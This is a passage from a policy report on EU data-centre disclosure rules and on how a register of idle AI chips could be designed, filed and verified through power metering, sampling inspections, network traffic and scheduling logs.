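According to Schmidt and Joyner, the Commission's first draft, circulated in December 2023, provided for the data to be "published in aggregated form". In early 2024 Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, each suggested the same new article. It would class all information on individual centres as commercially confidential and exempt it from freedom of information requests. The Commission's final text of March 2024 included the article almost word for word.

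The Commission told the journalists that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. An EU official, speaking anonymously, said the Commission had received many comments on the subject, analysed them and adopted a text that reflected them. The Commission's claim about its proposal is partly right, since the December draft already planned to publish only aggregated data. The companies' wording went further because it treated every individual figure as commercially sensitive in advance, whoever asked for it.

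Microsoft said that it supported greater transparency and was taking further steps towards openness "while protecting confidential business information". DigitalEurope did not respond.

Ten legal scholars told Investigate Europe that the clause could break EU transparency rules. They were mainly concerned about the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public access to environmental information. Jerzy Jendrośka, who spent 19 years on the body that oversees the treaty, said he could not recall a comparable case. Luc Lavrysen, a former president of Belgium's Constitutional Court, called the blanket clause a clear violation. Kristina Irion, who teaches information law at the University of Amsterdam, said authorities should decide case by case what deserves protection.

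The Regulation's introduction gives some support to Irion's view. It concludes that the reported figures must stay confidential because the Directive protects trade secrets and requires the database to be public in aggregated form, but it doesn't explain why each figure is a trade secret. It also says that operators should publish their information as well as send it to the database. Article 5 binds only the authorities, so an operator may publish its figures, but outsiders can't compare them with the ones it filed.

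Sources close to the Commission told the journalists that it feared operators would stop reporting if their figures became public. That fear may be reasonable, but 64 per cent of eligible facilities had failed to report even with the secrecy clause in force. The figures don't show whether even fewer would have reported without it.

*MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026) reports that 35 members of the European Parliament asked the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, in May 2026 to delete a clause they called "Microsoft's amendment". They called it unlawful and argued that the Commission had failed to balance commercial confidentiality against the public interest. The Commission was updating the rules at the time and had signalled that it would keep the clause largely intact.

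The critics' legal case would be weaker if applied to a register of idle chips. Electricity and water use affect the environment directly, but the number of chips waiting for customers is more a measure of a provider's sales. A company would therefore have a better argument for keeping that number secret.

### Efficiency labels from 2027

The update, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), was published on 21 September and kept most of the secrecy. Each data centre of at least 500 kilowatts that has filed the required figures is to receive an electronic label, and the first labels are due by 15 August 2027. CircleID's *EU Sets Sustainability Labels for Larger Data Centers* describes classes from A to G for energy and water efficiency. The database will generate the labels automatically every year from operators'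 reports.

The public will therefore learn a little about individual centres. According to InfoCom, all other figures about them remain confidential, and the rating scheme doesn't provide for publishing a centre's total electricity use. A resident or rival could not calculate a centre's utilisation rate from its label.

The energy class depends on PUE, which treats all electricity that reaches a server as useful, including the 200 watts an idle chip draws. Idle chips can still worsen a centre's PUE, because some cooling and other overheads don't fall when the work does. If the example centre's overheads were a constant 10 megawatts plus 10 per cent of its IT load, its PUE would be about 1.32 with 30,000 chips idle and about 1.27 with all 86,000 running at 700 watts. Older cooling equipment could make the same difference, so a poor class would be weak evidence of idle chips.

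A centre that hasn't opened can join the scheme voluntarily by filing the figures it expects to reach after two full calendar years. Once it opens, it must file actual figures from its first year. Officials could compare these with the forecast, as they could with the opening forecast in Warner's bill. But a centre could meet its efficiency target while half its accelerators were still in a warehouse.

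Parliament and the Council, which represents member states' governments, had two months to examine the new regulation. They can object to it but not change its text, according to Adnkronos' *Ue*. Parliament therefore couldn't use this stage to remove only the secrecy. Rejecting the regulation would have stopped the labels and left Article 5 in place. Without an objection or an extension, the two months would have ended around 21 November 2026. On 9 November, Legal 500's *Data Centre Energy Efficiency* (2026) still described the scheme as a proposal, with the first labels expected from August 2027.

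The European Commission is also considering minimum standards for data centres. Its *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026) invited comments until 14 December, and Mondaq's *Data Centres* reports that the Commission expects to adopt the standards in the second quarter of 2027. They would cover energy efficiency, water use, waste heat, services to the electricity grid and other sustainability criteria that the Commission has yet to settle. None of the criteria named so far would require operators to keep their chips busy or report how many are idle.

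### A duty to monitor, without a duty to report

The European Commission may soon need better figures for its own purposes. On 3 June 2026 it proposed the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), which aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Article 15 would require the Commission to monitor the computing capacity available in the EU, the demand for data-centre capacity and the gap between them. A company planning a data centre in an area with a serious shortage could cite the shortage to support its case for "strategic project" status, which can bring public support.

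"Available" could mean all installed capacity or only the part that is free. Installed capacity seems more likely, because the Commission has to compare the figure with demand to find the gap. A region could then be counted as having enough chips even if local companies struggled to rent any, for example because the idle ones lacked a suitable network.

Article 15 neither requires operators to report anything nor gives the Commission power to demand figures from them. The proposal's financial statement, which covers costs and administration, lists the data needed for Article 15 but leaves them out of its table of who would send what to whom. It provides for reusing existing data where relevant, so the Commission would probably start with the energy database, which has missing reports.

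The same statement comes closer to measuring idleness than the articles do. It proposes judging the law's success partly by the "utilisation rate of EU computing capacity" and the "share of idle capacity" across member states. It also proposes measuring total general-purpose and AI computing in FLOPs, which can't be calculated from the current database. But it doesn't define idle capacity or create any duty for operators. If the Commission used the formula for electricity, it could report the example centre as 47 per cent idle.

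Article 29 would let the Commission request information from cloud providers to design a method for assessing risks in public-sector cloud use. National authorities could inspect providers' premises, but only for their work on recognising services as suitable for public bodies. Neither power appears to cover a general count of idle chips.

Article 11 would require member states to create zones where data centres can get permits faster, and to prevent "speculative reservation" there, in which companies reserve resources and don't use them. These resources seem to be land and grid connections more than chips. An official enforcing the article might still ask why a company had reserved 100 megawatts and installed equipment for only 20, and the installed-power field could help answer that.

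The proposal would also help public bodies share idle machines. Articles 34 and 35 would establish the EuroCloud Federation, which public bodies could join voluntarily. Its platform would list available computing services. If a research agency had 500 chips free at weekends, another agency could use them, and the owner could charge no more than its costs. Unlike China's network, the federation would cover only hardware that public bodies own or control.

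The fee could discourage small users. The financial statement estimates it at about €75,000 per member in the second year, falling to about €30,000 once all the expected bodies have joined. At €2 a chip-hour, €75,000 would rent four accelerators on the open market for a year. An agency that needed fewer than four would have little reason to join for the chips alone.

Parliament and the Council must agree on the Act before it becomes law, and either could propose adding a reporting duty. The Commission could also improve its figures without waiting for the Act. It used September's delegated regulation to add fields on nuclear energy to the database, and the Directive's list of subjects to measure includes "power utilisation". A separate figure for the energy that accelerators use would probably fit under that heading. Officials could combine it with the accelerators' installed power to calculate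 a utilisation rate for AI chips alone. A count of idle chips is harder to present as a measure of sustainability, so the Commission might need a new law to ask for one.

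## What would a register of idle capacity contain, and how would it be run?

A law on idle chips would probably build on one of the chip registers researchers have already designed. Most of these track ownership but not use.

### Registers that researchers have proposed

Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, studied a register that the United States could set up on its own. Chip makers would register their high-end chips, and organisations would report each later transfer. The register would not show whether a chip was idle or in use. Registering chips at the factory looked fairly easy, because Nvidia and AMD held more than 95 per cent of the market and officials could work with two or three companies. Recording transfers looked harder, because the United States had no precedent for making two foreign organisations report a sale between themselves, although it already makes American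 organisations report transfers of military technology.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a registry of chip production and sales, and a chain-of-custody record with each chip's serial number, past owners, location and declared purpose. Auditors could review logs of how much a site used its chips, and software could flag a laboratory that used more chip-hours than its declared project needed. Nothing would flag a laboratory that used fewer, so unused chips would attract little attention.

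*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers its registry of chip owners and locations highly feasible within a year, if governments strongly support it. It also describes "compute accounting", a separate record of what the chips do. A data-centre operator would log its chips' jobs and then show that too few chip-hours were left over for a forbidden training run. Idle time matters here because an undeclared job could have run in any hour the operator lists as idle.

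The accounts would have to be very accurate. The example fleet's 86,000 available chips provide about 190 million chip-hours in a 92-day quarter. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 7 million of them, so an error of less than 4 per cent could hide such a run.

The same work cites Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) as an earlier source for the idea of an ownership registry. Under Shavit's plan, chips would occasionally save snapshots of the model weights they hold, so that inspectors could check a sample of chips for signs of a large training run. A directory of chip owners helps because inspectors can't draw a fair sample from an incomplete list. An unused chip would hold no snapshot of a training run, but the directory would still need to include it.

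The proposal for a census of existing chips comes from *Part III* of Aarne and Petrie's (2025) study of devices that could enforce limits on chip use. They would register data centres, chip factories, some chipmaking machines, and AI chips both with and without the devices. Their design comes closest to recording idleness because chips with the devices could have to log when they were switched on and off, and the owner would have to explain the gaps to inspectors. This is meant to stop someone from quietly switching off a chip to tamper with it. An unsold chip that is switched on and waiting for a customer would leave no gap, so the log would not show that it was idle.

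*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes the strictest duty. Each government would have to declare every "covered chip cluster" in its territory, meaning any set of chips with more computing power or more memory than 16 H100s. Chips count as a set if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers total more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they are networked to work together. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would have to be declared.

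The first declarations would be due within 120 days, with updates at least every 90 days. They would list the location, type, number and network links of the chips, with serial numbers where available. Governments would also have to give 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips, and wait for approval. Broken and surplus chips would count as working until officials had certified their destruction. The register would therefore include all 100,000 chips in the example fleet, including those in repair and in the warehouse, but would not record which were idle.

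Advocates of chip registers have suggested later adding data on chip use, so that officials could tell chips in a retailer's stock from chips running at full load. The rest of this section works out what this would involve.

### One declaration for each chip

In the invented case of the biotechnology firm, a leasing fund, a data-centre operator, a cloud provider and the firm itself all know something about the same 1,000 chips. If all four had to file and officials added up the filings, the register would show 4,000 chips, 1,200 of them idle.

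A simple way to avoid this is to put the duty on whoever controls the software that assigns jobs to the chips. In this example, that is the cloud provider. If the biotechnology firm had rented bare machines and installed its own scheduler, the firm would have the duty and the provider would only have to name the firm. The owner would declare chips with no scheduler, such as those in a warehouse. The data-centre operator could report the number of machines and their electricity use. Officials would compare these numbers with the other figures but never add them together.

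Serial numbers would catch most of the remaining duplicates. If two companies listed the same chip, officials could ask both who controlled it. The rule would have to require one serial number per package, because Nvidia has changed whether it counts a package with four dies as one GPU or four.

Chips also change hands within a reporting period. Suppose a provider transfers 1,000 chips to another provider after 30 days of a 92-day quarter. The first should declare 720,000 chip-hours and the second 1,488,000. These add up to 2,208,000, the total for 1,000 chips over the quarter. A lower sum would mean that some hours had not been declared.

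The leasing fund may be in another country. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), which proposes registering AI models instead of chips, points out that when a company registers, it normally has to name an agent who can receive legal papers. A chip register could require the same of foreign owners, so that officials had somebody to contact about undeclared chips.

### How large, and in what unit?

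The threshold should depend on how many chips a company controls, not on how many are idle. If the duty began at 1,000 idle chips, officials couldn't tell whether a company that filed nothing was below the threshold or breaking the law. With a threshold for total capacity, a company above it would have to file even when it had no idle chips. Counting all chips under common control would also prevent a company from avoiding the duty by splitting its chips into several clusters, which the 2024 US rule would have allowed.

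How low to set the threshold depends on what the register is for. The draft agreement sets it at 16 H100s because that many would need about two years to reach the agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP, even at 8-bit precision and 50 per cent utilisation. They cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. But according to the proposal, clusters of fewer than 100 chips could be quite difficult to find. By its estimates, data centres with 100,000 chips would be easy to locate and those with 10,000 probably would be too, while the difficulty of finding 1,000 chips is uncertain.

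A threshold of 1,000 H100s seems reasonable for a register concerned with very large runs. At 40 per cent utilisation, that many chips would take about 293 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, although they could reach 10^24 in 29 days. Aarne and Petrie argue for a low threshold partly because running costs would be low, which is fair for a list of owners that changes slowly. Figures on idleness need constant updating, so each additional small operator would add more to the cost. A law could set two thresholds, for example 1,000 chips for the list of owners and 10,000 for figures on idleness.

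Companies should report chips by model, and officials should convert them to FLOP/s. Suppose half of the example fleet's 16,000 unsold chips were an older model with a third of the H100's speed. All 16,000 together would equal about 10,700 H100s. If companies did the conversion themselves, some might count 8-bit operations and others 16-bit ones.

The draft agreement avoids that ambiguity with a measure called total processing performance:

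total processing performance = operations per second × bits in each number.

An H100 does 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and multiplying that by 16 gives 15,824 trillion. With 8-bit numbers it does about twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so the result is nearly the same. A similar rule would have settled whether the 2024 US threshold meant 50,000 H100s or 100,000.

### Idle states, places and networks

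Officials would learn very little about the example fleet from a single idle figure of 44,000. The form needs separate lines for chips that are uninstalled, in repair, unsold, and rented but running nothing. It also needs a line for chips running jobs, so that officials can check that the five lines add up to the total.

A company could list 4,000 working chips as "in repair" and use them in secret. Under the draft agreement, a broken chip stays on the register until officials certify its destruction. This rule would keep those chips in the total but would not prevent their secret use. A form could also include a question about how many chips had been in repair for more than 90 days.

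The law would also have to define a job. The easiest test is whether the scheduler has loaded a program on the chip. A chip with a stalled program would then count as busy, in line with the definition used here, and officials would not have to decide whether a chip becomes idle after a pause of five seconds or 30 minutes. But anybody could make an idle chip look busy by loading a program that does nothing. The register could list low-priority jobs that the operator can stop at any time separately.

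The form should record location more precisely than a company's address. For each idle state, it should give the site, the cluster, and how many of the idle chips share a fast network. If 9,000 of the 16,000 unsold chips were in one cluster and the other 7,000 were scattered in small groups, a training run confined to the 9,000 would need about 33 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, instead of 18 with all 16,000. The form should also give the speed of the links between clusters, because a yes-or-no answer about whether two buildings form one cluster would be out of date as soon as better training methods made slower links usable.

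The form needs to record how soon spare capacity could be ready. The options "within an hour", "within 30 days" and "no date" would probably be enough. Chips that a tenant has already paid for should have a separate entry.

### Penalties, and who keeps the register

A fixed fine may be too small to matter to a large provider. If the example provider charges $2 an hour for each of its 70,000 rented chips, it takes in about $3.4 million a day, or $1.2 billion a year. A penalty of $50,000 a day, the most that Senator Warner's bill would impose for negligence, would come to $4.5 million over 90 days. McKernon and colleagues propose fining AI developers a percentage of annual turnover for failing to register a model. For this provider, 1 per cent would be about $12 million.

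They would rely even more on making unregistered models hard to use, by requiring businesses to check that a model is registered before they use it. For chips, the equivalent would be barring manufacturers from repairing or updating unregistered ones. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* includes a similar idea, under which violators could lose access to firmware updates and design software. These sanctions would work well against a company that never registered its chips but would do little against one that registered them all and understated how many were idle, so the register would still need fines for false figures.

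Some advocates suggest a refundable deposit. The chip maker might pay 5 per cent of a chip's price at production, and the chip's owner would get the money back in instalments over five years for keeping its entry correct. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, the deposit would be roughly $1,560. The example provider's 10,000 uninstalled chips would carry about $16 million in deposits, a good reason to register the chips that officials are least likely to find on their own.

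In the United States, the obvious agency to run the register is BIS, the export-control agency that would have run the 2024 reporting scheme. Convergence Analysis also chose BIS, but described it as severely underfunded. A president could order BIS to create a register, but Congress would normally have to approve more money. To cover sales between foreign companies, the government could threaten to cut those companies off from American technology, but this would risk a dispute with its allies.

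An international body would cover more countries than a national one, but it would depend on governments to collect the figures. Under the draft agreement, each government would send its register to a technical body overseen by the United States and China. McKernon and colleagues prefer national registers in compatible formats, run by governments with little outsourcing. That seems the more practical start for idle chips, because a national authority can order a company to correct its figures, whereas an international body would first have to ask the company's government.

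### Four timings

The hardest choice is how often companies must report. Suppose the example provider's 16,000 unsold chips are in one cluster, and a customer uses all of them for 18 days from 5 August 2027, long enough to reach about 10^25 FLOP. Quarterly declarations describe the position on 30 June and 30 September, both outside those 18 days, and the second declaration is due on 15 October.

| Timing | What officials learn about the run | When |
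|---|---|---|
| Standing inventory, updated when chips are sold or moved | Nothing, because the chips have the same owner and location | Never |
| Quarterly count on the last day | Nothing, because 16,000 chips are unsold on both dates | Never |
| Quarterly count with averages | The average number of unsold chips fell to about 12,870 | By 15 October |
| Notice when a large block becomes or stops being idle | A block of 16,000 chips is no longer idle | By 12 August |
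| Continuous data feed | 16,000 chips have started work | 5 August |

A standing inventory is still worth having. It is the cheapest of the four timings, and the other three depend on it because officials can't judge an idle figure without knowing the total capacity.

The quarterly count misses the run because it falls between the two dates. Monthly reporting would not reliably fix this, since a run from 5 to 23 August also falls between the end of July and the end of August. Reporting averages would be an improvement and would take little extra work, since the provider's scheduler already has the data. But officials would receive them up to 53 days after the run had ended, when the model might already be in use.

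The notice in the table assumes a rule that an operator must tell officials within a week if at least 5,000 chips on one network stay idle for 14 days, and again within a week when the number of idle chips falls below 5,000. The second notice is the useful one here because it would arrive with about 11 days of the run left. A chatbot company whose chips are idle only overnight would never have to send either notice.

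The rule must count how many chips are idle rather than track individual chips, because a scheduler that moved jobs around could keep 16,000 chips idle all year without leaving any single chip idle for 14 days. A provider could also restart the 14-day count by running a trivial job on every chip once a fortnight. A rule that applied when chips were idle at least 90 per cent of the time would prevent this.

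With a continuous feed, the scheduler would send its figures to officials automatically. Hourly readings from each of the 86,000 available chips would total about two million a day, which a computer could easily handle. An hourly total for each cluster would be enough for most purposes. Officials would find it harder to decide which changes to investigate, because thousands of chips at a cloud provider start and stop work every day for ordinary reasons. The 10,000 chips in the warehouse would send nothing, so the owner would still have to declare them by hand.

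An inventory with quarterly averages seems sufficient for most operators. Notices could be limited to companies with blocks of capacity big enough for a very large training run. A government would need a continuous feed only if it expected to act within days, for example to confirm that a company had paused training.

### A sample declaration

The example provider might file the following for that quarter. This example assumes that only the unsold chips changed state and that the provider controls the scheduler for all its tenants.

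| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Declarant | Example Cloud, as owner and cloud provider |
| Person responsible | Head of infrastructure |
| Period | 1 July to 30 September 2027 |
| Chips | 100,000 H100s, with a list of serial numbers |
| Peak speed | 9.89 × 10^19 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision |
| Location | 86,000 at Site 1, 4,000 at a repair centre, 10,000 in a warehouse |
| Largest unsold block on one fast network | 16,000 chips, at Site 1 |
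| Available to a new customer | 16,000 within an hour, 4,000 more within 30 days, 10,000 with no date |
| Idle but reserved by tenants | 14,000 |

The second part of the form gives the state of the chips.

| State | On 30 September | Quarterly average | Range during the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not installed | 10,000 | 10,000 | No change |
| In repair | 4,000 | 4,000 | No change |
| Installed, unsold | 16,000 | 12,870 | 0 to 16,000 |
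| Rented, running nothing | 14,000 | 14,000 | No change |
| Running a job | 56,000 | 59,130 | 56,000 to 72,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 100,000 | No change |

If the declaration is true, officials can tell that a customer could get 16,000 connected chips within an hour, enough to reach 10^25 FLOP in 18 days. They can also tell that the provider is not short of hardware, since it has 10,000 uninstalled chips. An official looking for emergency capacity would know whom to call, though the figures would be at least two weeks old.

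The average for unsold chips was 3,130 below the figure for 30 September. Over the 2,208 hours in the quarter, that difference comes to about 6.9 million chip-hours, close to what a run of 10^25 FLOP needs. The range shows that at some point every unsold chip was in use. An official might reasonably ask the provider about this.

The official could not conclude that anybody had trained a large model. Hundreds of small customers could have used the same number of chip-hours, or one customer could have run a finished model. The figures also fit other patterns, such as 8,000 chips working for about 36 days with a brief period when all 16,000 were busy. The official could narrow this down by asking for the largest number of chips that any one customer used, but that would require information about busy chips as well as idle ones.

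A much larger gap is in the last state on the form, which covers the 56,000 chips that ran jobs all quarter. Some of them could have spent 18 days on a training run of the same size without changing any number in the declaration. The form also doesn't record why tenants left 14,000 chips unused. Nor does it show whether the provider left other chips off the list, or whether the chips it called idle really were, which only independent checks could establish.

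### How much work would it be?

No published estimate covers the time companies would spend reporting to a register of idle chips. The closest estimate, for the 2024 US rule, is about 333 hours a year for each company. A register of idle chips would drop that rule's questions about models and safety tests but add a breakdown of idle states, so a company might spend a few hundred hours in the first year connecting its scheduler and stock records to the form. After that, 20 hours a quarter seems plausible for a provider with good records. These are guesses, and a company that has bought several smaller companies with different software could need far more time.

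The cost would be negligible for a large provider. At $100 an hour, 333 hours of work cost about $33,000, which the example provider earns in roughly 14 minutes. An operator with 1,000 chips, 700 of them rented at $2 an hour, takes in about $12 million a year, so the same work would cost it 0.3 per cent of its revenue, a noticeable but small amount.

The total filing time depends mainly on the threshold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that thousands to tens of thousands of data centres worldwide use more than one megawatt, or about 1,000 H100s' worth of power. Many of them have no AI chips. If 2,000 operators each had to spend 80 hours a year on filing, the total would be 160,000 hours, 32 times the estimate for the 2024 rule.

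McKernon and colleagues keep the burden of their model registry low by asking mostly for information that developers already have, and by letting them confirm or correct it only twice a year. The same approach would suit the list of chip owners. Figures on idle capacity filed every six months would be too old to use, so companies would have to automate their reporting to keep the burden low.

BIS would also need staff to read the declarations, and the number would depend on how many companies had to file. Fifteen companies filing every quarter would send 60 declarations a year, which one person could read closely. If two thousand operators filed, they would send 8,000, and reading them at an hour each would take about five people working full time. That doesn't include telephoning companies or visiting sites, and BIS would have to find the money for the staff.

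## How could a regulator check that chips declared idle are idle?

The sample declaration lists 100,000 chips, 16,000 of them unsold on 30 September. It would be false if the provider owned 105,000 chips or if some of the 16,000 were working. Officials would check sales records and inspect buildings to find missing chips, and check electricity use and computer logs to find secret work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates hidden data centres from unreported work inside known ones. Checking that the list is complete matters more than checking for secret work, because even perfect meters on the 100,000 listed chips would not detect another 5,000 in a different building.

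### Has the company declared every chip?

Officials can start with the sellers' records:

chips a company should hold = chips delivered to it − chips it has resold − chips certified as destroyed.

Suppose sellers report delivering 108,000 chips to the example provider, which has since resold 3,000. It should hold 105,000, so a declaration of 100,000 leaves 5,000 unaccounted for, and serial numbers would identify them. This check works best for new chips because, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Millions of older chips are already in use without any central record, so officials would depend on old sales files and what the owners tell them.

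Customs records are a weaker check. Ansari rates analyzing trade data as possible now, and describes research that uses customs codes to find chips passing through third countries to avoid export controls. But one of those codes, 8542, covers all integrated circuits, and a finished server usually crosses a border under another code. Customs data could suggest that a country has imported far more hardware than its companies have declared, but would not show who has it.

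Serial numbers are also easy to copy. A secret cryptographic key inside each chip would be harder to fake and would let the chip respond to signals from servers at known locations. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay in the response limits how far away the chip can be. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Only chips with power can respond, so this method couldn't locate the 10,000 in the warehouse.

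Inspectors can also visit and count. They don't have to check every chip, because a random sample finds false entries with a probability that *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* uses for testing new devices:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − share checked)^(number of false entries).

If 1 per cent of the 86,000 chips listed at Site 1 were missing, inspectors who looked for 300 of them in the racks, chosen at random, would find at least one missing about 95 per cent of the time. They would need roughly the same sample for a fleet ten times as large. They should also choose racks at random and look up the serial numbers of the chips inside, because checking only listed chips would miss any that the company never listed.

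Neither kind of sampling finds undeclared buildings. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would search for them with intelligence work, electricity records, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which are visits to sites a government suspects. Electricity records are a good starting point for large sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the draw of 100,000 H100s, with their servers, at about 130 megawatts, and cites an estimate that only about 500 data centres worldwide have more than 10 megawatts of capacity. A national regulator could ask electricity companies for their largest customers and visit the ones it didn't recognise, but it could easily miss 1,000 chips in an ordinary office building, where an employee's tip might be the only clue. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower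 programmes ready to use, but say their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

### Six ways to check for work

Once officials trust the list, they can ask whether the chips declared idle are doing anything. The table gives two sets of readiness ratings. The 2024 ratings come from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, where "high" means no major technical obstacle is known and "medium" means some invention is still necessary. The times cover design and introduction and assume strong political support. The paper expresses low confidence in most of these estimates. The 2026 ratings are Ansari's and have four levels: deployable now, near-term, requiring research, and speculative.

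| Method | What it measures | 2024 rating | April 2026 rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity metering | Energy used | High for sensors, 1–2 years | Deployable for rough detection; near-term for identifying AI work |
| Heat and cooling data | The same energy, after it has become heat | High for infrared satellites, under 1 year | No separate rating |
| Network traffic | Data moving between chips | High for sensors, 1–2 years | Deployable if officials use the provider's records |
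| Scheduling and billing logs | Jobs that the operator's software recorded | Medium for full accounts of chip use, under 1 year | Deployable |
| Powered-down racks | Whether the chips have electricity | High, under 1 year | Deployable, through inspection |
| Reporting built into the chip | Operations the chip has done | Medium, 2–5 years | Requires research |

Checking that chips declared idle are idle is easier than most of the problems these ratings address, because any sustained work contradicts the declaration. Telling permitted inference from forbidden training, for example, requires an inspector to compare two kinds of heavy work.

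### What an electricity meter would show

An H100 in a standard server is rated at 700 watts, so 16,000 of them draw 11.2 megawatts at full load. The two idle figures in the table are Lei and colleagues' readings from one university GPU, which may have been a different model.

| State of the 16,000 chips | Draw per chip | Total | Gap from full load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full load | 700 W | 11.2 MW | None |
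| Program loaded, doing nothing | 110 W | 1.76 MW | 9.4 MW |
| No program loaded | 35 W | 0.56 MW | 10.6 MW |

Whether a meter for the whole site would show this gap depends on what the other 70,000 chips are doing. In the European example, the site's computing equipment drew 45.2 megawatts on average. If the 16,000 chips went from idle to full load, the total would rise by more than a fifth. Officials with hourly readings would see the jump but wouldn't know its cause, because the 56,000 chips already running could produce the same rise if each drew about 180 watts more, as they might when customers moved from light to heavy work.

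A data centre's power use can change sharply during a training run even if no idle chips start up. When Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model, power use across the data centre fluctuated almost instantly by tens of megawatts, according to a report quoted in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Batteries can also hide real changes by smoothing them out before they reach the meter. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), which models how to find undeclared training from a facility's meter, assumes that the power supplies, wiring and any storage pass the load through unchanged. It also treats the building's overhead power use as fixed, although fans and pumps speed up on hot days.

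A separate meter on the electrical feed to the 16,000 chips would be much better. Its reading at full load would be 20 times its reading with no program loaded, and work elsewhere on the site wouldn't affect it.

The remaining error comes from not knowing exactly how much an idle chip should draw. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, derive a limit on the work that a perfectly accurate power meter could miss. If the machine has time to spare, the limit is

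hidden operations = (uncertainty about the declared work's energy + uncertainty about overhead energy) ÷ least energy per hidden operation.

Overhead here includes cooling and the power that a chip draws when idle. Kimpson and colleagues calculated from measurements on Nvidia A100 GPUs that hidden work could, in the worst case, equal 116 per cent of what the machine could do at its declared precision. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because hidden work may use less precise numbers, which the chip processes faster. They also found a schedule that hid at least 41 per cent. The worst case fell to 5.9 per cent under the strictest conditions they considered, which included allowing an inspector to repeat the declared work.

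Those percentages are for machines with declared work, whose energy use is hard to predict exactly. A chip declared idle has no work to predict, so only the overhead is uncertain. Suppose officials had to accept anything between 35 and 110 watts per chip as idle. Across 16,000 chips, that 75-watt difference adds up to 1.2 megawatts, enough to run about 1,800 of them at full load while the others drew 35 watts. Those 1,800 would need about 160 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, compared with 18 days for the whole cluster.

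If the rules required idle chips to have no program loaded, and their power draw then varied by only 5 watts, the allowance would fall to 80 kilowatts, enough to run about 120 chips. Those chips would need nearly seven years. These figures are optimistic, because a chip running slowly can do more arithmetic per unit of energy, and the power draw of the fans and ordinary processors in the same servers also varies. Even so, defining the idle state precisely would probably improve the check more than using a better meter.

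### A sensor on every chip

Officials could also measure each chip separately. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of its current. The probe detects fluctuations in the current, not the total power. A program learned the patterns of inference and idleness from reference recordings, which included no AI training, and then flagged any five-second window that didn't match those patterns.

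The program flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. It wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of idle windows. When it ran continuously and raised an alarm only after flagging three of five consecutive windows, it detected all 188 episodes of training mixed with inference, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

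This result is useful progress, because Ansari had written in April that no published study gave false-positive rates for detecting training from power use. But one false alarm in 8.8 hours on one chip would mean about 1,800 an hour on 16,000 chips, although a single alarm is too little evidence for a reliable rate. Officials could choose to investigate only when hundreds of chips raised alarms together, but they would still need 16,000 probes. Nobody knows how well the method works on thousands of chips in a commercial data centre, and Kimpson's test model had 168 million weights, far fewer than the largest models.

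The method also depends on trustworthy reference recordings. When Kimpson left idleness out of the reference entirely, the monitor raised an alarm during almost all of the idle time, so an inspector would have noticed the mistake. Other errors made the monitor miss training without raising any alarm. Inspectors can test for these errors by running known training on the chip and checking that the monitor reacts, but the test doesn't expose every corrupted reference. For a register of idle chips, the recordings would need to cover only idleness, and inspectors could watch them being made from start to finish.

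Earlier methods instead learned to recognise training from examples. Kimpson reports that two of them, both from 2026, did so with 97 and 98 per cent accuracy, but that their detection rates fell to between 43 and 88 per cent against some disguises that weren't in their examples. An additional test raised one method's detection rate to at least 98 per cent.

### Heat, network traffic and logs

Almost all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, so cooling data measures the same thing as a power meter. If water flowed past the 16,000 chips at 270 litres a second, it would warm by about 10°C at full load and by half a degree with no programs loaded. This reading changes more slowly than an electrical one and is less precise, but it doesn't depend on the electricity meter, so it could reveal a second power supply that the meter didn't cover. Infrared satellite images can help find a working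 data centre, but they probably couldn't show that 16,000 chips inside a busy one were idle.

Network traffic is a better sign of large training runs. Chips in a training run exchange corrections after each round of calculation, while an idle cluster exchanges almost nothing. An inspector could use the traffic counts that network switches already keep, or install taps, which copy the data passing between chips. Baker and colleagues think engineers could add taps to existing hardware, although the strongest versions would need new equipment beside the chips. Traffic is a much weaker sign of inference, because a copy of a model that fits inside one eight-chip server can run all day and send out only short pieces of text.

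Officials could limit the network as well as watch it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes separating chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Inspectors could confirm the wiring in person and by camera without seeing anyone's code. The chips could still serve customers, but they would be hard to combine for a large training run unless training methods improve enough to work over slow links.

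The operator's scheduling logs give the most detail for the least money, because officials could read each chip's idle hours directly from them. But the operator controls the logs, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says a summary log could probably be falsified if none of the work it lists is repeated. Logs are therefore most useful when checked against another record. If a log shows 5,000 fully loaded chips finishing a job at 2 a.m., the power on their feed should drop by about 3 megawatts then. If tenants paid for chip-hours that the log lists as unsold, the accounts won't match the log.

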